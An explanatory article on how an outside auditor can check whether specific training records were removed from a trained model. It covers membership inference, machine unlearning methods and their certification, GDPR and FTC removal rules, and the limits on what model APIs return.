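# Verifying whether specific training data were removed from a trained model

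## What is a data-removal audit, and who needs one?

A data-removal audit tests whether a trained machine-learning model still behaves as if it had learned from certain records after its owner reports removing them at someone's request. The auditor usually has the records but cannot look inside the model, and so must judge from the model's answers.

Liu and Tsaftaris first posed the problem in this form in *Have you forgotten?* (2020), using an example from medical imaging. Several hospitals form a consortium and pool their scans to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "healthy" and "diseased", because one site's scans rarely have enough variety. One hospital then withdraws and asks the consortium to delete its scans from the shared databases, which is routine. It also wants the model to "forget" the scans, which in this field means that the model should behave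 as if it had never been trained on them. Liu and Tsaftaris asked only how the hospital could check that this had happened, not how the consortium could achieve it. They thought checking should come first because without it anyone can claim that a model has forgotten.

Liu and Tsaftaris also simulated the scenario with real images from the Automated Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge, a collection of heart scans from 150 patients made on two MRI scanners of different magnetic strength. They treated the 17,408 images from the weaker scanner as data from the hospital that stays, and the 7,936 images from the stronger one as data from the hospital that leaves. The classifier had to label each image as normal or as one of four heart conditions.

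The query dataset is the set of scans whose removal is in doubt, and the target model is the model under test. The provider is the party that trained the target model and controls access to it, in this case the consortium. The auditor may be the hospital, a regulator, or someone acting for either.

### Why deleting the files leaves the model unchanged

A classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes the pixels of a scan and returns a probability for each class. For a patient with dilated cardiomyopathy, an enlargement of the heart, it might return 0.82 for that condition and 0.09, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 for the other four classes. The model's confidence on this scan is the probability it gives to the correct answer, 0.82. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, since a model that gives 0.82 to a wrong diagnosis and 0.09 to the right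 one has a confidence of 0.09.

Training sets the parameters, which start at more or less arbitrary values. A program feeds in a batch of scans whose diagnoses are known and computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis. A confidence of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a confidence of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.01. The program works out which direction to move each parameter to lower the penalty, moves it a little that way, and goes on to the next batch. Liu and Tsaftaris ran their classifiers through the whole training set fifteen times.

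The finished model consists of its design and the final parameter values. Every training scan helped set those values, but the model doesn't use the scans after training. If a consortium deletes the departing hospital's scans from all its servers, the classifier will still return exactly the same probabilities. To change those probabilities, the provider has to train again without the scans or adjust the existing parameters, which is the aim of machine unlearning.

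This also makes removal from a model harder to confirm than removal from a database, where an inspector can query an entry and see that it is gone. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding et al., 2026) points out that verification for a model is only ever probabilistic, and that a person without privileged access cannot tell whether the provider has acted on a removal request at all.

An audit is possible because models tend to be more confident on records they were trained on. Each adjustment during training raises the model's confidence on the scans in the training set, while its confidence on other scans rises only as far as they resemble those. A classifier learns some general features, such as the outline of an enlarged chamber, that carry over to new patients, but it also learns details peculiar to single images, such as a smudge or an odd crop, that help only on those images. Here, a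 model has memorised a record if it behaves measurably differently on that record because it was trained on it.

Models tend to be more confident on records they were trained on, but this can easily mislead an auditor about a single record. A model may assign 0.99 confidence to a typical case of dilated cardiomyopathy that it never trained on, and 0.6 to a blurred scan from its training set. The auditor would need to know what the confidence would have been without training on the record, and cannot measure that on the target model.

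The gap also varies by task. *EMA* (Huang, Li and Li, 2021) compared models' outputs on records inside and outside their training sets. The two groups were easy to tell apart for a model that recognised handwritten digits, but closer together for one that classified chest X-rays as pneumonia or normal. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because an answer with two options carries less information than one with ten. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different kinds of network and very different images, which may explain part of the difference.

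### Membership inference

The audit is closely related to membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Huang and colleagues write it as a function $h(x; f)$ that gives the probability that record $x$ was used to train model $f$. A cut-off turns this probability into a yes or a no. The simplest version classifies a record as training data whenever the model's confidence exceeds some threshold. Researchers developed the technique as an attack on privacy. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, showing that a person's scan was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. A data owner auditing a removal uses the same signal to protect their data, and wants a verdict on a whole set of records instead of a single one.

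### The problem stated formally

Let $D$ be the training dataset and $f_D$ the target model that the provider obtained by training on it. The auditor has a query dataset of $N$ records with their correct labels,

$$D_q = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)\},$$

and can obtain the model's probability outputs $f_D(x_i)$ for each of them. The confidence on record $i$ is the entry of $f_D(x_i)$ that belongs to the correct label $y_i$. The auditor does not know $D$ and cannot see the parameters of $f_D$, for reasons that are mostly commercial and practical. The task is to decide whether $f_D$ still memorises $D_q$.

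Two further assumptions make the task manageable. The first is that the auditor knows how the provider trained the model, or at least the model's design, and can build similar models for comparison. The second is that $D$ and $D_q$ come from the same known domain, such as heart scans of a certain type. Liu and Tsaftaris say the problem is intractable if the training data could come from any domain.

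The definition doesn't cover partial removal. In one test, Liu and Tsaftaris trained a model on all the images from the weaker scanner and a tenth of those from the stronger one, and they counted "not forgotten" as the right verdict. By that standard, a query dataset counts as removed only when none of it is left in the training data, which seems to be what a hospital withdrawing its data would want.

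The two papers also word the question inconsistently. Liu and Tsaftaris sometimes ask whether the model *used* the data and sometimes whether it *retains information* about them, while Huang and colleagues ask whether it has *memorised* them. These questions usually have the same answer. But a record can be in $D$ and leave no measurable trace, in which case an auditor who sees only outputs cannot detect it. The formal problem is therefore about memorisation.

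Liu and Tsaftaris treat the audit as a separate problem because datasets can overlap. A patient may have visited two hospitals in the consortium, or two data suppliers may have worked with the same hospital. A model trained only on the remaining hospitals' scans can then be quite confident on the departing hospital's scans too. They argue that membership inference is used when a model is suspected of having used some of the query data, to identify which, so it will report members here even if the provider removed everything. An audit has to establish that the model has not used the data, so it must account for the similarity between the datasets that would exist regardless.

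To address this, they use a calibration dataset of the same kind of data that certainly contains none of the query records. The auditor uses it to learn what unseen data look like. Huang and colleagues accept the need for calibration but build their audit directly on membership inference, so the two groups disagree about how much of a barrier overlap is.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An audit can return "removed" when the data are still in the model. This false clearance harms the people the records describe. Their scans still influence a model they wanted their data removed from, someone may still be able to infer that they were in the training set, and the hospital has told them in good faith that their data are gone. A regulator who relies on the result will also close the case.

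The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the audit returns "not removed" when the data are gone. The provider has done what the hospital asked but may still face a fine, a second round of training, or an order to destroy the model. If the classifier is in clinical use, destroying it would also take it away from the remaining hospitals and their patients.

Lin and colleagues note that unlearning tends to make a model less accurate and so less valuable, which gives a provider a financial reason to do as little of it as an auditor will accept. A provider that removes too little benefits if the audit wrongly clears it, which is an argument for strict tests. But stricter auditing also produces more false accusations, as their model of an inspection regime shows. In it, the auditor runs several independent tests and declares a breach if the provider fails any of them. Suppose each test catches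 half of all real breaches and wrongly accuses a compliant provider 5% of the time. Ten tests will then catch a real breach 99.9% of the time ($1 - 0.5^{10}$) and wrongly accuse a compliant provider 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Repeated tests of the same trained model with the same records would hardly be independent, so both figures would be lower in practice, but they would still rise together as tests were added.

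Papers use "false positive" to mean different things, which matters when comparing their error rates. Liu and Tsaftaris use it for a false alarm, where a model is wrongly judged to have used the data. Huang and colleagues mostly use it for a false clearance, where data still in the model are judged "forgotten".

### Who can demand removal, and what proof the law asks for

In Europe the main authority is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gives people the right to have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay". *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the grounds, which include data the organisation no longer needs, withdrawn consent where no other legal basis exists, a successful objection, and unlawful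 processing. Because the right belongs to the person the data describe, the hospital in the 2020 scenario could not invoke it itself. It would have to rely on its agreement with the consortium or act on its patients' requests.

Article 17 of the GDPR sets no test for whether data has been erased. An organisation that receives an erasure request normally has a month to tell the person what it did, or why it refused, and that message may be all the person sees. A more general rule, Article 5(2), requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's principles.

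Whether any of this applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national regulators, addressed that question at Ireland's request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, published in December 2024. The Board rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it stores only parameters. It wrote that information from training records may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and may be recoverable from them. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant for every person whose data went into it. Regulators have to decide this case by case and can't rely only on the provider's claim that a model is anonymous.

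The Board wants regulators to look at the provider's design choices, its documentation, and its records of who tested the model, when, how, and with what results. The attacks it lists for such tests include membership inference. It warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It also wants the assessment to cover the risk from people with direct access to the model, which an auditor who sees only outputs cannot measure.

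That evidence, however, concerns whether the model as a whole is anonymous. If the consortium retrains without the departing hospital's scans, it has removed them completely, but the model may still hold recoverable data about other members' patients and so fail the anonymity test. The opinion comes closest to a removal audit in a list of optional safeguards, where the Board suggests that providers let people submit claims of memorisation, with the means of reproducing it, so that providers can try unlearning techniques in response. This leaves the complainant to find the evidence. The Board also says that if a provider has used data unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the problem, but the Board sets out no procedure for confirming that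 a retrained model is free of the unlawfully used data.

EU law on this point may soon change. Member states agreed their position on the data-protection part of a reform package, the Digital Omnibus, on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes a new article that would let organisations process personal data without consent to develop and run AI, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Many providers already rely on this basis, though its use has been legally contested. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data. None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its own position only in February 2027. If the article passes, the usual route to erasure would probably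 change, because people who never gave consent cannot withdraw it. They would have to object to the processing or show that it was unlawful.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 17, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, has ordered companies to destroy whole models. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it first did so in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The company had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, but the FTC (2021) alleged that it kept them indefinitely.

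The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. As proof, Everalbum had to submit a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and the FTC reserved the right to inspect records and interview staff. The FTC did not require a test of any model, and arguably did not need one, because a company that must destroy every model developed with the data must do so whether or not the model memorised any of it. The remaining question is whether the company destroyed them all, and probability outputs are little help in answering it.

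The FTC's use of this remedy looks less certain in 2026. In March it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of giving an outside company nearly three million user photos in breach of its privacy policy. The FTC's published terms bar OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, and according to Law360 the settlement requires no deletion of data. Law360 saw the case as a sign that the agency may be moving away from deletion remedies, although FTC official Mark Meador said the same day that all options were still available. In June the FTC did order an education-technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed the records of more than 10.1 million students, as Mealey's reported in *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

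Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, had received the OkCupid photos. The FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. Clarifai certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It did not respond when Reuters asked how many models there had been or how long they had been in use.

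## How does an audit differ from machine unlearning, and what counts as removed?

Machine unlearning changes a model to remove the influence of certain data, while an audit checks whether data were removed and leaves the model unchanged. An unlearning method takes a trained model, its training data and a list of records to delete, and returns a new model. Usually only the provider can run it, because only the provider has all three inputs. An outsider can run an audit, which needs only some access to the target model and the query dataset, called the forget set in papers on unlearning.

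Earlier research on unlearning gives some support to Liu and Tsaftaris's argument that checking should come first. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) assume that the provider is honest, but they also require it to convince users that their data are gone. They say that retraining from scratch gives the data owner a certificate of removal. However, that certificate is of little use to someone who cannot verify that the retraining took place.

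An auditor must define removal before checking for it. The definitions come from research on unlearning, and they do not all agree. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, that a model can pass one test of removal and fail another, which lets a provider publish only the favorable result.

### What the provider may have done

The simplest way to remove data is to train a new model from scratch without them. Two such runs on the same data end with different parameters, because training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the data in random order. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define unlearning as successful if the models a method would produce over many repetitions have the same distribution as models trained without the removed data. Retraining from scratch meets this standard by construction, but it is often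 too expensive for today's largest models, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a less compute-intensive scheme called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training. The provider splits the training data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. To delete a record, the provider retrains only the model whose shard held it. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the provider saves the parameters before adding each slice, so retraining can restart from the last save made before the deleted record was added.

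With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues deleted 8 records from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that drop to about two points.

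These savings apply to small requests. Sharding helps only while the number of requests stays below about three times the number of shards. If the heart-scan consortium had spread its images at random over 20 shards, every shard would contain some of the departing hospital's thousands of images, and the consortium would have to retrain everything. To avoid this, it would have needed to plan for the departure, for example by giving each hospital its own shard.

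According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA matches retraining exactly only if the deletion requests do not depend on the models the provider has published. A hospital that withdraws its data because the classifier does badly on its patients would, strictly speaking, break that condition.

For some simple models, exact deletion needs no retraining at all. Suppose a model predicts a value $y$ from one measurement $x$ as $wx$, and picks the $w$ that minimises the sum of squared errors. The solution is

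$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2}.$$

With three records, $(1,2)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,7)$, the upper sum is $2 + 6 + 21 = 29$ and the lower sum is $1 + 4 + 9 = 14$, so $w = 29/14$, or about 2.07. To delete $(3,7)$, the provider subtracts 21 from the upper sum and 9 from the lower sum. That leaves $w = 8/5 = 1.6$, exactly what training on the other two records would give.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a longer procedure that also selects one of the model's settings automatically and uses the model to label extra images. Both steps involve choices that a deletion could change, so the method finds the ones close enough to be affected and rechecks only those. Its results matched full retraining for all 2,400 deletion requests tested.

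The method can reduce accuracy because its sums work only if the way each image is turned into numbers is fixed in advance. With hand-designed filters for this step, the model classified 49% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Using a large pretrained network instead raised that to 98%, but the method cannot remove the influence of any pictures used to train that network.

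An ordinary neural network has no such sums to subtract from, because each training step depends on all the steps before it. Most unlearning methods for these networks are therefore approximate, adjusting the existing parameters to try to get close to a retrained model. A provider can keep training on only the remaining records and let the effect of the deleted ones fade. It can also run training backwards on the deleted records, so that the model's confidence on them falls, or alternate between the two. Or it can use the curvature of the training penalty to estimate how far the deleted records moved the parameters, and move them back by that much. For neural networks, these methods come without a guarantee.

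Providers of generative models can also leave the model unchanged and add an output filter, which blocks certain answers before they reach the user. Because the parameters stay the same, Bogen and colleagues doubt that filtering should be called unlearning, although papers often call it that. They think a filter would probably not satisfy a law that required the removal of a training record, but might be enough where the harm lies in what the model shows to users.

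### Certified unlearning and what epsilon means

Between exact deletion and heuristics lies certified unlearning, which comes with a proof of how far the result can be from a retrained model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, introduced the definition, adapting it from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Let $U$ be the model after unlearning and $R$ a retrained model, both random because training is random. The two are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

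$$P(U \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in T) + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P(R \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(U \in T) + \delta.$$

For example, $T$ could be all models that give a certain scan a confidence above 0.9. Suppose retraining produces such a model 10% of the time and $\delta$ is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, unlearning must produce one between 9.0% and 11.1% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the range is 3.7% to 27.2%. If $\varepsilon$ is 50, the factor $e^{50}$ is about 5 followed by 21 zeros, and unlearning may produce such a model almost never or almost always.

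The same numbers limit how well anyone can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Suppose an examiner receives one of the two, chosen by a coin toss, and must identify which it is. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the examiner can be right at most 52.5% of the time. The limit rises to 73.1% with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and is practically 100% with an $\varepsilon$ of 50, so a certificate at 50 gives no useful assurance. The other parameter, $\delta$, is roughly the probability that the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails, so it should be tiny.

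Removal requires more than parameters that end up close to those of a retrained model. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each record has a feature that no other record has. Training gives that feature a non-zero weight if the record is in the data and a weight of exactly zero if it is not. If an unlearning method shrinks the weight from 0.5 to 0.001, the model is very close to a retrained one, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the record was there.

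Their remedy adds a random term to the penalty during the original training, which shifts all the weights by unpredictable amounts. To delete a record, the provider makes one correction based on the curvature of the penalty. The random shift hides the small error this correction leaves. For squared-error models like the one above, the correction is exact and $\varepsilon$ is zero, as it is for full retraining.

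The noise lowers accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured 94.8% for this kind of certified removal, against 96.2% for exact deletion on the same task. The proof also requires a convex (bowl-shaped) training penalty, which neural networks do not have. It starts from the deletion of one record, and Guo and colleagues find that the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of records deleted one after another. A hospital that withdraws thousands of scans should therefore ask how many deletions a certificate covers.

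### Four meanings of "removed"

A provider that reports removing records could mean that the current model was never trained on them, that it is indistinguishable from a model retrained without them, that its outputs no longer reveal them, or that it retains no trace of them. Each of these claims can be true while another is false.

A model can be indistinguishable from one retrained without the records even though the provider used those records to make it. The value 1.6 in the example above comes from sums that once included $(3,7)$, and no test of 1.6 alone could reveal that. The history matters, however, to anyone who also saw the earlier model. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case. If a curator publishes an exact total, then publishes it again after Alice withdraws her figure, the difference between the two totals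 is Alice's figure.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the same effect on their exactly deletable models. An attacker who saw only the new model did no better than chance at picking out the deleted records. After a batch of 250 deletions, an attacker who also had the old model scored the deleted record higher in about 95% of comparisons between a deleted record and one that was not deleted. After a single deletion, the deleted record almost always scored higher.

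A model can produce records it was not trained on. Bogen and colleagues point out that a retrained language model may generate a deleted phone number because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Similarly, an image model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman could still generate recognisable images of him, perhaps because the remaining data include people in Halloween costumes. In their more troubling medical example, a patient withdraws their data, but the model keeps learning from similar patients. A user who enters the withdrawn patient's address and age may then get a correct answer about that patient's health. An auditor would be wrong to take this answer as proof that the model had used the patient's data.

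Conversely, records can disappear from a model's outputs but remain in the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and tried 14 ways of making it forget the digit 3. One was to delete the output for "3". The network can then never answer "3", so it gets a perfect score on any forgetting test that counts how often it recognises one. But its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, are unchanged. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the values in those layers, could recover the digit as well as before.

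The same experiments show that requiring a model to retain no trace of the removed data is too strict. Probes of the five comparison networks could still partly pick out 3s, even though those networks had never been trained on one, because a 3 resembles digits they had been trained on. Some of the 14 methods removed too much, leaving less trace of the 3 than retraining did. This doesn't indicate complete removal either, because it also makes the model distinguishable from one that was never trained on the data.

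Regulators have not settled on one meaning of "removed". The FTC's order against Everalbum depended on whether data had been used to develop a model, so it would arguably still have covered a model after exact deletion, while the EDPB's anonymity test depends on what someone could recover. Liu and Tsaftaris judge removal from a model's outputs, so a "removed" result from an audit like theirs can support the claim that the target model behaves like one trained without the query dataset, but it cannot establish how the provider produced that model.

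### Auditing an algorithm and auditing one model

A certificate of unlearning applies to a procedure across all its possible random choices. A single finished model therefore has no $\varepsilon$, just as a single roll of a die is neither fair nor unfair. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly note that models trained on the same data can have different parameters, and that models trained on different data can have the same ones. Testing a certificate requires running the procedure many times.

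Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turned this into a guessing game. For image classifiers they used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They kept 40,500 training images in every run and set aside another 4,500 as candidates for deletion. For the heuristic methods, each run went as follows:

1. Pick half the candidates at random and train a model on them together with the 40,500. The other half plays no part in the training.
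2. Run the unlearning method to delete the chosen half.
3. From the new model's confidence on each candidate, name 1,500 images as deleted and 1,500 as never used, and leave the remaining 1,500 open.
4. Count the correct guesses.

If unlearning were perfect, the auditor could not tell the deleted images from the unused ones and would get about 1,500 of the 3,000 right. To do better, the auditor first does 50 practice runs, which show how confident the model tends to be about each image when it is deleted and when it is never used. The auditor then guesses whichever case better fits the observed confidence, which is a form of likelihood-ratio test.

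The last step converts the score into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, which is easiest to follow in the version with only six candidate batches. There are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, so after perfect unlearning the auditor names the right three 5% of the time. Suppose instead that every unlearned model is within $\varepsilon$ of a retrained one, with $\delta$ at zero. Two unlearned models are then within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and the chance of naming the right three is at most

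$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon} + 19}.$$

This is 28% for an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and 95.5% for an $\varepsilon$ of 3. If the auditor is right far more often than a claimed $\varepsilon$ allows, the claim is false. Sarmasarkar and colleagues report the largest $\varepsilon$ they can rule out with 95% confidence.

The auditor in this game can run the training and unlearning procedures as often as it likes, on data of its choosing. It also knows the initial parameter values and the order in which the data arrive. It can see the finished model's outputs but not its parameters.

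The table gives the bounds that Sarmasarkar and colleagues found. A higher number means stronger evidence that the method failed to remove the data. In the "random" column, the deleted images are a random sample. In the "by class" column, they come from mostly different classes than the images that stay. The last column is for a small text model trained on Shakespeare, where the deleted data are the lines of certain characters.

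| Unlearning method | Images, random | Images, by class | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature-based correction | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Alternating forward and backward training | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.2 to 14 |
| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 84 | 16 |
| Backward training on the deleted data | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Model clipping (certified) | 0 | 0 | not tested |

On images, the heuristic methods often score an $\varepsilon$ above 50 or 60, which is far too high to be meaningful. Model clipping, a certified method that repeatedly shrinks the parameters and adds noise before a final round of ordinary training, scores zero. Rewind-to-delete, another certified method, also has small bounds. It goes back to a saved earlier version of the model, continues training from there without the deleted records, and adds noise at the end.

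The curvature-based correction scored worst. Its inventors had proved that it was certified for convex penalties, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran it on a neural network, where the proof does not apply. Adding more noise lowered the bound from 142.5 to 28.5 and then to 0.2, but it also lowered accuracy on new images from 51% to 42% and then to 19%.

The high scores are strong evidence that the heuristic methods left the data in, but the low scores of the certified methods are much weaker evidence of removal, because those methods faced an easier test. Sarmasarkar and colleagues gave the auditor 4,500 single images to guess about for the heuristic methods, but only six batches of 750 for the certified ones, where noise hides the effect of a single image. By their formula, the test with 4,500 images could have given a bound of up to about 1,000. With six batches, even perfect guesses over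 100 runs would give a bound of only about 3, so the auditor could not have disproved a claim that $\varepsilon$ is below 50.

Two details add to the doubt. Model clipping scored zero even with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, a setting at which the certificate gives no meaningful guarantee. Either its noise removes far more than the theory can prove, or the test is too weak to detect what remains. The proof for rewind-to-delete holds only if every training step uses the whole dataset, and training that way produced a classifier with about 4% accuracy, which had learned so little that there was little to remove.

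Sarmasarkar and colleagues acknowledge that their test may be weak, so they also tried two simple convex problems, where theory and measurement should agree better. The agreement was somewhat better, but in the closer of the two cases, a method certified at an $\varepsilon$ of 10 still gave a bound of only about 2.5. The main test also assumes that $\delta$ is zero, whereas the certified methods guarantee only a small positive $\delta$. Extending the test to a positive $\delta$ gave bounds too loose to use.

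An outside auditor could not run this test on the consortium's classifier, because that would require the other hospitals' scans, the training and unlearning code, and enough computing power to repeat the whole process dozens or hundreds of times. One run took 45 minutes to an hour for the small networks in these experiments, and the test is infeasible for the largest models.

Even with more access, the auditor could not play the game on the classifier now in use. The game compares the deleted half of the candidates with a random half that never entered training, but the consortium trained on all of the departing hospital's scans. A regulator could order the consortium to play the game on fresh data, and a bad score would be a good reason to reject its unlearning method. A good score would not show whether the consortium ever applied that method to the classifier. For that classifier, the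 auditor has only one finished model and has to get its comparison from other models, trained on data it can obtain itself.

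## Why does the auditor usually see only probabilities?

An outside auditor can rarely inspect the target model's parameters, partly because most users never receive a copy of the model. Huang and colleagues note that providers offer most healthcare models through an application programming interface (API). A hospital's software sends a scan to the provider's computers and gets an answer back, while the parameters stay on those computers. In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) conclude that tests of unlearning have to work on inputs and outputs alone. They add that this suits audits, where someone independent of the provider may have to run the test.

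The parameters are also valuable. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it, and the departing hospital might join a rival consortium. The parameters may also contain recoverable personal data, as the EDPB warned, so giving them to one hospital could disclose data about other hospitals' patients.

The most direct check would be to search the training data for the departing hospital's scans, but the consortium may not be free to show an outsider the rest of the data, which describe other people. Opening the files would certainly expose those people's data, and even ordinary queries can do so.

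The data owner usually has no right to inspect any of this. The GDPR gives regulators the power to examine an organisation's systems, and the FTC reserved the right to inspect Everalbum's records for itself. A hospital could negotiate inspection rights before it contributes any scans, when it has more bargaining power.

Some companies, however, publish their models' parameters, as Google does with its Gemma family, so anyone can run those models on their own computers.

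### Levels of access

The list below runs from the least access to the most, with what an auditor could compute at each level.

1. The label or text alone. The auditor can count how often the model is right on the query dataset, and can alter a record step by step to see when the answer changes.
2. The label with probabilities. The auditor can compute the confidence on each record, how those confidences are spread over the query dataset, and how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers.
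3. Outputs plus knowledge of the training method. The auditor can train similar models on data it controls, with and without the query records, and see which ones the target model resembles.
4. Intermediate activations, the values inside the hidden layers. The auditor can train a probe on them, as in the experiments on forgetting the digit 3.
5. Parameters. The auditor can run a private copy without limit and compute the gradient for each query record, which is the change that one more training step on that record would make. Records the model has already fitted give small gradients, although easy records it has never seen do too.
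6. Training records and logs. The auditor can search for the query records and for near-copies of them. If the logs include the random starting values and the order of the data, the auditor can also repeat the training and check that it produces the deployed model.

The order is a little artificial, since an auditor might know the training method and still see only labels. Only the last level bears directly on whether the provider used the records, rather than on whether the records left a trace. Even there, the auditor has to trust that the logs are complete.

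Mazhar and Galhotra warn that a black-box test tends to be less thorough and may detect a problem without locating it. They tried to compensate with background knowledge in experiments on a related question, whether a model still depends on a deleted attribute, such as smoking, rather than on deleted records. They retrained a heart-disease model without the smoking column, then queried it with altered patient records, guided by a diagram of which attributes influence which. Two standard measures of importance suggested that smoking no longer mattered, but the guided queries showed that it still affected predictions through blood pressure and body mass index. However, the data were partly synthetic, and the researchers knew the true diagram. An auditor of a real model would have to use an approximate one.

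### What the two founding papers assume

Liu and Tsaftaris call their setting gray-box, although their introduction also uses the word "blackbox". Their auditor knows the model's design, for example that it is a neural network, and sees the model's outputs before any threshold turns them into a decision. They justify this access to the outputs by saying that providers typically return the unthresholded value as a rough measure of certainty.

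Huang and colleagues call their setting black-box and describe it as similar to the gray-box one. Their auditor has the probability outputs and the algorithm that trained the target model, so both papers work at the third level. The "black-box" auditor knows more than the "gray-box" one, because a design specifies the layers of a network, while a training algorithm also includes settings such as the size of each adjustment and the number of passes through the data.

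These training settings affect a model's confidence. Huang and colleagues trained their digit classifier for 50 passes and their X-ray classifier for 30, with far smaller adjustments. If an auditor guessed 5 passes instead of 50, the comparison models would probably be less confident on their own training data than the target is on its own, and the difference would have nothing to do with the query dataset. Liu and Tsaftaris formally require only the design, but in their experiments the target and comparison models also shared the training settings, including the 15 passes.

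### What current services return

Both papers need probabilities, and the large general-purpose services increasingly withhold them.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Services that report these probabilities give them as logarithms, or "logprobs". A logprob of −0.2 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82. Logprobs let developers use a language model as a classifier. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide from July 2025, gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to label a sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. Developers could request logprobs for the 1 to 20 most probable tokens at each step.

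Google has since withdrawn logprobs from its Gemini 3 models. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that requests that had worked until that day were failing. A developer, J_Kvt, later asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply on Google's forum was that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return logprobs. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a user in the earlier thread had lost them there too. A new auditor may not have that option, because Google has limited the 2.5 models on its Gemini API since 18 September to people who were already using them, according to its release notes (Google, 2026).

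At OpenAI, whether an auditor can see token probabilities depends on whether the model reasons, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for token probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none", which some models do not offer. A user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

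| Provider | Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None, text only |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 per step, by users' reports |
| Google | Gemini 3.x | None, text only |

Google Cloud's migration guide for Gemini 4 does not mention token probabilities. It tells developers to remove several other controls that an auditor might want, including temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token.

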